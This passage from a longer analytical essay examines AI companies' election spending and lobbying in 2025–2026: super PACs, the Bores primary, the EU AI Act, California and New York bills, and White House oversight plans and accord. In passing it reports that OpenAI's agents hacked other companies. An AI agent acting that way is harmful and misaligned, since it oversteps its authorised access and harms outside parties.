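Election spending was much larger. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025) reported that Leading the Future, a network of political committees, launched in August 2025. Its early backers included Andreessen Horowitz, the AI search company Perplexity, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reported that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have since given $25 million each and the Brockmans $25 million.

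Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national framework that would override state laws on AI. Its supporters argue that 50 sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). The group started this campaign for preemption almost a year before the labs' leaders began advocating pacing AI development. Brockman has since co-written OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on AI capability. He could consistently support both if the national framework included those limits, but the donation records can't show whether he donated for that reason.

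The Leading the Future network copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry set up for the 2024 elections. Fairshake raised a large sum and spent it opposing candidates who favoured strict crypto rules and supporting friendly candidates in both parties. It helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, according to Fortune (2025). Leading the Future also works with both parties, through Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

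AI super PACs often run ads that have nothing to do with AI. Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online ad campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Think Big praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", while another ad called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". A voter could watch either ad without learning that AI investors had paid for it.

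The Fairshake model works mainly through fear. If a committee spends $10 million to defeat one legislator, a hundred others may decide not to sponsor a similar bill, without the committee spending anything on them. This deterrent effect doesn't appear in the records, so they could understate the influence of a committee that legislators fear and overstate the influence of one they no longer fear.

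### The rival network and Anthropic's money

Supporters of stricter rules founded a rival network, Public First, a few months later. It also has an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's non-profit, Public First Action. Anthropic had forbidden using the money for election ads, though news outlets widely assumed it would pay for them. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that the company revealed the restriction only after the publication asked whether the gift complied with a ban on political contributions by government contractors. According to Transformer, the misunderstanding probably helped Public First, because candidates and donors believed it had a rich backer.

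In July Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million for Public First Action on the same terms. Both gifts support "public education and policy" work, and the company says the group can't use them to influence any candidate's election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei also gave the Public First network $1 million of his own money.

Even with this restriction, Anthropic's donation can help the group influence elections. Lawyers usually take the tax rules to mean that a non-profit of this kind must spend less than half its money on election campaigning. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on education, it can spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections without spending any more on education. The line between education and campaigning is also unclear. In one ad, the group said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman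 Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. This doesn't necessarily count as campaigning because the group didn't tell anyone how to vote.

Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days. Its organisers attributed the surge to anger at the industry's spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The group doesn't disclose its donors, so outsiders can't verify the total or the explanation.

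Meta has its own committees, which have concentrated on state elections. AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) describes two of them, the American Technology Excellence Project and a California committee. A Meta vice-president told Quartz that the company was responding to a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations". Tallies of spending on congressional races leave this money out, so they understate Meta's election spending.

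### The fight over Alex Bores

By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million in the congressional primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly. Bores was the obvious choice for a committee that wanted to make an example of someone, because he had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and was running for a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan.

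By mid-February, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm was putting in $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the June primary, the figures had risen to about $8.1 million against him and $15 million for him, as Sataua reports. These add up to slightly more than Sledge's total, probably because the two counts include different committees or dates. Outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million on the race, making it the most expensive House primary of the election cycle.

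Bores lost, even though his side of the AI fight spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, so the network kept one supporter of regulation out of Congress but another took the seat. The $8.1 million spent against Bores may still discourage some legislators from sponsoring AI bills, though others may be encouraged that the attack by AI investors brought him $15 million in support.

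### A complaint about hidden payments

In May a watchdog, the Campaign Legal Center, accused Think Big and American Mission, the two arms of Leading the Future, of hiding whom they paid. Think Big had reported sending 96.8% of its spending, over $6.4 million, to Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had sent 94.4%, over $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the ads began, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) adds that they are Delaware companies whose official addresses are mail centres.

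The Campaign Legal Center argues that the two companies must have passed the money on to established advertising firms, which the law requires the committees to name. It suggests those firms may have wanted to avoid publicity, or trouble with politicians who expect consultants to work for only one party. These are allegations, not FEC findings, and they concern where the money went. The super PACs did name their donors. If the complaint is right, the filings still show accurately how much each committee spent on a race, but not who made the ads.

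### Retreat and defeat

Leading the Future became much more cautious after the primaries. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, though its network held $34 million in cash. Sledge calculates that 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

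The focus on primaries also has a more ordinary explanation. Most congressional seats are safe for one party, so the primary decides who wins them. Primary turnout is low, and voters can't rely on party labels, which makes them easier to persuade. A committee that wants allies in both parties also has reason to avoid contests that could decide which party controls Congress. But strategy may not be the whole explanation. The network had planned to spend $125 million on the midterms, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026), and it finished with just over $20 million unspent.

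AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle but did badly in the close races in November. The table lists six of those races, using figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | Money from the industry's side | Money from the safeguards side | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Annie Andrews (D) |
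| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Sam Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Don Davis (D) |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Jared Moskowitz (D) |
| Colorado 8th | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama 2nd | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) |

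Democrats won all six races, whichever side's money was involved. They also took control of Congress that night (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so most of these Republicans might have lost even without AI money in their races. The money is most likely to have changed the result in South Carolina, where Andrews used the spending against Graham and called her "Data Center Darline", but nobody knows how Graham would have done without the $4 million or more.

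### Counting wins

Both networks claimed success. Leading the Future said it was "proud" after all three Republicans it had backed won in the first primaries in March, and its strategist Zac Moffatt later told Fox News that its wins had let it expand into more races. Axios wrote that the March results all but guaranteed three new lawmakers friendly to OpenAI, but one of the three, Buckhout, lost in November. Public First described the November results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" and said little about Singer and Marques.

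A committee can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are likely to win anyway. If it backs 90 certain winners and loses all ten of its close races, it can truthfully report a 90% success rate. In *Election results*, Molly White, a writer who tracks crypto and AI money, therefore sorts races by how close forecasters expected them to be. She treats a general-election race as competitive only if forecasters rate it a toss-up or as leaning to one party. She counts money for the favourite in any other race as backing a likely winner.

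The best example in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) is Fairshake, whose spokesman claimed wins in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White found that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and ten of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. It lost in Ohio, where crypto committees spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

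White also reports that the side with crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. That figure is easy to misread because most of the money came from crypto, and the AI committees included in the total opposed each other.

Discounting safe seats is the right way to test whether money won elections, but it misses two possible effects of spending. Heavy early spending may turn a close race into a safe one, and a donation to a certain winner may still bring the committee something, such as gratitude or a returned phone call. White thinks such benefits are one of the reasons committees donate to certain winners.

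### Does the money change policy?

Spending records can't show whether the money changed the outcome, even for the races and bills they cover best. A company may lobby hardest when it expects to lose, which would make lobbying look useless, or when it expects to win and wants to shape the details, which would make lobbying look powerful. The records also leave out private conversations. The best evidence comes from other industries, where researchers have found ways around some of these problems.

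In a 2016 study, the economist Karam Kang collected data on every energy bill before Congress in 2007 and 2008 and the lobbying on each. Kang then estimated a model in which companies on both sides choose how much to spend. Lobbying had a very small estimated effect on whether a policy became law, but its average return was more than 130% because the policies were worth so much to the companies. This supports the earlier arithmetic about small changes in the odds, though the estimate depends on how well the model describes companies' behavior.

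John de Figueiredo and Brian Silverman (2006) studied universities that lobbied for earmarks, grants that Congress writes into the budget for a named recipient. Each dollar of lobbying brought in $11 to $17 if a senator from the university's state sat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, and $20 to $36 if its representative sat on the House Appropriations Committee. Other universities gained roughly nothing from lobbying.

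Lobbyists' revenue also depends on their political connections. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) studied former Senate staff who had become lobbyists and found that their revenue fell by 24% when the senator they had worked for left office. Their knowledge of policy had not changed, so clients had evidently been paying partly for access.

Donations can buy access too. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016), a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters, all of whom were donors. The group told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that the supporters had donated. Those offices made a senior official available three to four times as often as the others. The random assignment makes this strong evidence that donations increase access, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone changed a vote.

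Studies of what contributions do for companies are less encouraging to donors. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch (2020) found no significant gain in share prices when candidates the companies had supported narrowly won rather than lost. Shares should have risen if having those candidates in office were worth much to the companies. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on contacting voters and found that contact had, on average, no effect on whom people chose in general elections. Persuasion was more effective in primaries, which supports the ordinary explanation for where Leading the Future spent its money.

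Each dollar spent on lobbying will probably do less to decide whether a slowdown law passes than it did to win earmarks for universities. A grant to one university has hardly any opponents, and few voters hear of it, whereas rich companies are on both sides of the dispute over the pace of AI, and the public is paying attention. Lobbying may have more effect on technical details, such as which models a waiting period covers, because few people outside the companies will follow those closely.

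## What happened to particular bills and agreements

Legislators publish each draft of a bill, so anyone can check what they removed or softened after companies complained. Letters, leaked papers and interviews sometimes reveal who persuaded the legislators. Since 2022 technology companies have fought over rules for advanced AI in Brussels, Sacramento, Albany and Washington, and legislators have usually ended up with a weaker rule rather than none. The main exception is the White House, where two plans for overseeing AI stalled in 2026 after executives spoke to President Trump.

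### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, would have regulated AI according to its use. Software that screens job applicants would have counted as high-risk and had to meet standards for data, documentation and human oversight, while spam filters would have faced almost no rules. The proposal did not address general-purpose models, which can both screen applicants and filter spam. In 2022 member states and the European Parliament began to add rules for these models.

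Time magazine obtained OpenAI's lobbying papers and published them in June 2023. In a seven-page paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, OpenAI opposed an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. The company argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. Parliament's version of June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk and gave the makers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties.

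OpenAI's point was reasonable, since a model's danger does depend on its use. But a month earlier its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models. The company's private advice in Europe, given shortly before his request, was milder.

Mistral, a Paris start-up founded in 2023, joined the lobbying that autumn. Cédric O, one of its advisers and shareholders, had been France's digital minister until the year before. Mistral wanted the law to regulate products but not the underlying models. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules on foundation models with codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties.

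They didn't get this. The agreement of December 2023 requires makers of general-purpose models to document them, follow copyright law and summarise their training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses "systemic risk". Makers of such models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Mistral benefited from an exemption that spares open models some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of Parliament who had heard that strict rules would hand the market to large American companies.

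Companies had much better access to officials than their critics did. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outside groups in 2023, 84 of them with companies or trade associations. But the French and German governments wanted national AI industries anyway, and Mistral may have been telling French officials what they already believed.

The EU has since loosened the law. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, signed a letter asking for a two-year pause in applying it. In November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Parliament and the member states backed a delay in March 2026. The companies' letter may have contributed to the delay,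 but the technical standards that businesses needed to comply were also late, and the Trump administration was attacking EU technology rules. The duties for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Mistral had lobbied over, took effect in August 2025 as planned.

### California and New York

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill stricter than Europe's law, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The version of the bill, SB 1047, that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February would have required developers of the largest models to certify their precautions under penalty of perjury and be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have created a state agency to oversee them and allowed the attorney general to sue them before anything went wrong.

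Anthropic wrote to Wiener in July offering to support the bill if he dropped the agency and the penalties that applied before any harm occurred, and made companies liable for catastrophes that resulted from poor precautions. Wiener's August amendments made most of these changes. They also removed the threat of perjury and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz still opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Elon Musk supported it.

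Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. But exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and puts most of its duties on the richest developers, so size can't have been his whole objection. SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, and that probably mattered more.

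After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener built SB 53 around their recommendations for transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection. A summer 2025 version would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed federal or European rules instead. The signed law allows something similar, but only for incident reports and only where suitable federal rules exist. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before the final vote.

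New York's RAISE Act changed even more between passage and signature. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and industry groups spent the next six months urging Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or weaken it. She first proposed replacing nearly all of it with the text of SB 53. The bill's sponsors, including Alex Bores, won back a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a new state office to oversee the law. Hochul signed it that December on the condition that the legislature make the agreed changes.

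| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as agreed with Hochul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Write a safety plan; release no model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
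| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training; 30% for repeats | $1 million | $10 million; $30 million for repeats | $1 million; $3 million for repeats |

The largest change is in the first row. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act could have made it illegal to release a dangerous model. Under the two current laws, a company mainly has to say what it will do about the danger and then do it. A $1 million fine is also trivial for a company that spends billions on computing.

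Lobbying is a plausible cause of Hochul's changes, since they moved the bill in the direction the industry wanted, but she may also have had other reasons. She said she wanted New York and California to have consistent rules, which companies and the public might both prefer. Trump had also signed an order threatening state AI laws about a week earlier, so a law close to California's may have seemed easier to defend.

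Anthropic's position has moved the other way. In 2024 it opposed penalizing companies before any harm had occurred, partly because nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its chief executive now wants government to be able to block a training run. Models have become far more dangerous since 2024, which is a good reason for the change. The change could also reflect Anthropic's competitive position, since it was behind its competitors in 2024 and is now among the leaders. Its letters and essays are equally consistent with both explanations.

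### The attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause barring states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the clause. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and many child-safety groups opposed it, as did Dario Amodei in the New York Times.

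Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the clause's main supporter in the Senate, rewrote it so that states would have to accept the moratorium to get certain federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for laws protecting children and musicians, but withdrew her support a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

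The margin makes the industry's defeat look more complete than it was. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the moratorium's remaining supporters knew they would lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. A day earlier the vote might have been close. The moratorium also had unusually strong opponents in governors and attorneys general, who have their own staff and voters and direct access to senators. It would have taken power from them in particular.

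Supporters of preemption then tried to add it to the annual defence bill in late 2025, but failed, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so Trump used the order to create a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court, and to threaten to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. He also asked officials to write a proposal for Congress.

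The White House sent that proposal to Congress on 20 March 2026. It called for preemption but included no bill text. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for Lobbyists* (2026) quotes the co-president of Public Citizen, who called preemption "Big Tech's top policy priority" and the only binding part of the framework. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist whose clients include the self-driving car company Waymo, expected it to run "headfirst" into some lawmakers' reluctance to override the states.

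On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that combined preemption with regulation. It would require large developers to undergo an outside safety audit twice a year and bar states from passing new AI regulations for three years. Four days earlier, a dozen congressional aides had returned from a three-day trip to Austin, where they met executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that the ITI Institute, whose parent is a trade group that lobbies for preemption, paid for the trip. The aides included senior lawyers from the subcommittee responsible for AI and the legislative directors of two leaders of the House Democrats' AI task force.

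A 269-page draft can't have been written in four days, so the trip can't explain most of it, though the friendships may affect later versions. Companies had already been making the same case in Washington for more than a year. The draft also doesn't contain everything they wanted. Shaw reports that the trade group and its members favour voluntary safety standards, whereas the draft's audits are compulsory. The trade group still praised the draft, and Public Citizen condemned it. Both evidently thought the restriction on states would help the industry more than the audits would hurt it.

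### The order Trump postponed in May

The Trump administration spent 2025 removing AI rules but began to consider new ones in the spring of 2026. According to Tech Brew, the probable reasons were Anthropic's Mythos model, which was alarmingly good at hacking, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. David Sacks, who favoured deregulation, had also left his post as AI czar in late March. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, took over much of his role and were more worried about security than he was.

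Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026) says that officials discussed some of their plans with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in late April. By 21 May they had an executive order ready that would have set up a voluntary programme in which companies could share new models with the government for testing up to 90 days before release. The order would also have given the Treasury a leading role in finding and fixing security flaws, which puzzled some people in the industry because other agencies usually do this work.

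Trump postponed the order a few hours before the signing ceremony. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks had spoken to him since the previous evening. Semafor reported that the three men persuaded the White House to call off the order, with help from sympathetic officials on the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. One of Semafor's sources said OpenAI supported the order.

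Musk called the claim "false" and wrote that he still didn't know what was in the order, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*. Other accounts give most of the credit to Sacks. Politico reported that he rang Trump on the morning of the ceremony without telling White House staff. Officials had thought Sacks supported the order, but the night before the ceremony he began to worry that a voluntary review could later become mandatory, as governments do sometimes turn voluntary schemes into law.

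Trump may not have needed much persuading. He told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," and added that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. One of Axios's sources said that he "just hates regulation". His advisers were also divided, which would have given a last-minute call a better chance of working. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), relaying Politico's reporting, describes three camps among senior officials, one of which wanted lighter regulation to help American companies compete with China.

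### The oversight body and the private calls

Companies' next joint effort was a public letter. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked other companies, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other technology companies urged policymakers not to restrict open-weight models broadly, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*. None of the leading labs was publicly asking for a broad ban, so if Washington does not restrict open models, that will be poor evidence that the letter worked. The letter may have mattered more as a warning to officials who were considering pre-release tests, because these are hard to apply to models that anyone can copy and modify.

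The same month, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American securities firms, which fund it and have representatives on its board. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. The White House version would have tested advanced models for dangers before companies released them widely. This goes beyond FINRA's role, since FINRA has almost no part in approving new investment products.

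In mid-August officials presented the plan to Trump and to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump phoned Zuckerberg to discuss it in the week of 17 August, in a call that Business Insider revealed in early September. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng, which relays the report in detail, a senior White House official said that Zuckerberg opposed the plan. Another person familiar with the conversation said that Zuckerberg hadn't asked Trump to change his position, only that anyone appointed to the body should share Trump's views on AI, which most people take to be permissive. Meta declined to comment.

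Even the milder version describes an attempt to influence policy, because a testing body run by people who dislike testing would do little testing. The conversation would not appear in any lobbying report.

The plan survived that call for a while and was still alive on 4 September, according to *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026). On the same day, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) described the alternative as a system of voluntary ratings. Industry would have run either one, so the dispute was already about which companies would oversee the others, and how strictly.

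The Wall Street Journal reported on 17 September that Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang had each raised objections with Trump, and that the White House had then stopped pursuing the plan. Accounts of the timing differ. *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the Journal's report, says the three men spoke to Trump separately over "recent weeks". *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026), an investment site's version, puts all the calls in the previous week. Zuckerberg spoke to Trump in August, so this can be right only if he called again.

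All three companies, which are among the richest in the world, argued that the body would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, their rivals or customers. This concern about regulatory capture has some merit, because an industry-funded body needs technical experts and the leading labs employ most of them. Congress could have addressed it by giving the seats to people with no stake in any lab, but nobody appears to have proposed this to Trump.

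The three companies also had money at stake. Duprey points out that they have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to AI infrastructure, and slower releases would delay the return on it. But Google has made similar investments and its AI chief proposed the body, so spending alone doesn't explain who opposed it. Their positions in the AI race explain more. Meta and SpaceXAI were behind the three labs that they expected to dominate the board. Nvidia doesn't compete with the labs, but it would rather sell chips to many strong customers than to three.

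Musk's part in this is compatible with his public endorsement of Amodei's essay on 12 September, five days before the Journal's report, although the two seem at odds. He wants competing labs to test each other's models, which would give SpaceXAI an equal role, whereas others might dominate a new body. He could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to let Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decide how. The example shows that a public endorsement of pacing is weak evidence of which specific proposal a company will support.

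As in May, factors other than the calls could explain the outcome. Wiles and Bessent wanted more oversight, and *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), Hindustan Times' copy of the Journal's story, reports that senior officials had been meeting almost daily to plan it. Sacks, by then advising Trump again, was arguing for as little regulation as possible. Trump said that slowing AI would help China and that the government already had the powers it needed.

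### The White House accord

Twelve days after the Journal's report, Trump had lunch with the industry's leaders and announced a voluntary agreement that Zuckerberg had come up with. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) recounts that Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and they talked about AI. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch, while Huang gathered support among the guests. Politico confirmed the story with five people, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had helped to shape the text.

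Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page accord on 29 September. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Companies are to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give their safety staff enough power to stop models from hacking. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that outside evaluators are to assess each company and an independent board committee is to review its progress.

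The accord has no penalties, no deadlines and no limit on how fast anyone may improve their models. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". Its text, however, describes a different arrangement, in which "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is very close to what Zuckerberg had been saying all month, that each lab should look after its own models and set its own pace.

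The accord is the clearest case of influence over wording in 2026. An opponent of a coordinated slowdown wrote the first draft, and the text that everyone signed contains his main principle. It is much less clear that the accord replaced anything stronger, because Trump had already dropped the oversight body and the realistic alternative may have been no agreement.

Amodei signed the accord and told reporters that it was "a start". Zuckerberg also called it "a start". The accord accepts that lawmakers or regulators might eventually have reason to make its steps compulsory. Sacks treated the matter as settled, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Signing was a small concession for Anthropic and OpenAI because they had already promised outside evaluators more access than the accord requires. Refusing would have antagonised a president whose support they need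 for a stronger rule. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

*Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that at the White House, Huang challenged Amodei's warnings and led a push to rename AI "super intelligence". On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term. He also asked Congress to write it into law. The change could cause confusion about Sanders and Casar's bill, which would ban "superintelligence". If that word becomes the government's name for all AI, including spam filters, the bill will sound absurd to anyone who hasn't read its definition.

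### What Congress did

On the day of the lunch, the Senate declined to consider a bill with binding requirements. The bill, from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers of frontier models would have had to give the board access at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can prevent, and that Cruz objected.

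Warner can't have expected the request to succeed, but it forced Cruz to give his reasons in public. Cruz said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against losing to China. Companies constantly make the last two arguments, but Cruz had been making them for years too, and there is no public record that anyone asked him to object.

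He does not oppose all legislation, and said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, supported compulsory testing before release. The parties disagree most about whether a federal law should override state laws and who should be liable for harm. A bill needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so these disagreements could block legislation even if no company lobbied against it.

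Johnson offered "steady hands at the wheel" but proposed no legislation. He told reporters that technology had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI, Duball reports. This is an odd reason to wait, since the technology will presumably keep changing. Waiting suits companies that want no federal law but frustrates those that want one to override state laws.

The November elections may change this more than any lobbying campaign. Gold (2026) reports in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that some industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress even as they had lunch with Trump. Democrats won control a month later. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, had wanted Congress to take it up between the election and the new session, but it had not passed by early December.

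The White House hadn't settled its position either. Trump set up a "super intelligence" task force in the autumn, which had to reconcile what *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) calls "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Wiles, who had coordinated AI policy for eight months and was one of the officials most inclined to oversight, then left as chief of staff. Her departure could affect policy as much as a phone call from Zuckerberg. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* describes the attempt to replace her work.

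### What people close to policymaking report

Interviews can uncover influence that leaves no draft or letter behind. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how companies affect policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, or influencing what officials regard as the problem. Thirteen described direct advocacy, ten described companies funding or co-opting academic researchers, and nine described companies controlling the information that regulators receive. Seven mentioned the prestige of technology companies, and seven mentioned the media.

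Those numbers count how many experts thought of a channel and can't measure how much it changed policy. The interviews also took place before AI companies began asking for a slowdown, and the experts mostly worried that capture would produce weak rules or none. Agenda-setting still describes much of what happened in 2026 well. A president who already sees AI as a race with China doesn't need to be persuaded about details such as the 45 days in a testing bill.

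*Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, used lobbying papers and interviews with participants to examine the code of practice that helps companies comply with the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Model makers had their own workshops with the experts drafting the code, while most of the roughly 1,000 other participants were limited to large online meetings and written comments. Both groups are campaigners and had reason to look for corporate influence. The Commission could reply that the drafters had to consult the companies that would follow the code. Meta refused to sign the final code, so the workshops didn't give every company what it wanted.

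Researchers can establish from such cases who spoke to whom, in what order, and whether the wording then changed. They can't observe what would have happened without the lobbying, so the best they can do is compare cases. Companies lost when they asked the Senate to take away states' power to regulate AI and governors and attorneys general publicly opposed them. They did better when they objected to a plan that one man could drop and had never much liked.

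Even the effect of the executives' calls to Trump is hard to judge. Suppose he had a 30% chance of approving the oversight body before the calls and a 5% chance after them. The calls would have removed most of the plan's chance of approval, but there would have been a 70% chance of him dropping it without them. A reporter would have written the same story whether or not the calls changed his decision.

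## Plans to share the gains, and how the industry has lobbied on them

Anthropic and OpenAI published plans in 2026 for spreading the income from AI more widely. The plans go well beyond anything Congress is seriously considering, but they are vaguest about what AI companies would pay. Technology companies have sought tax breaks for the equipment AI runs on, and a few technology billionaires paid for most of the campaign that defeated a wealth tax in California.

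### What the two labs propose

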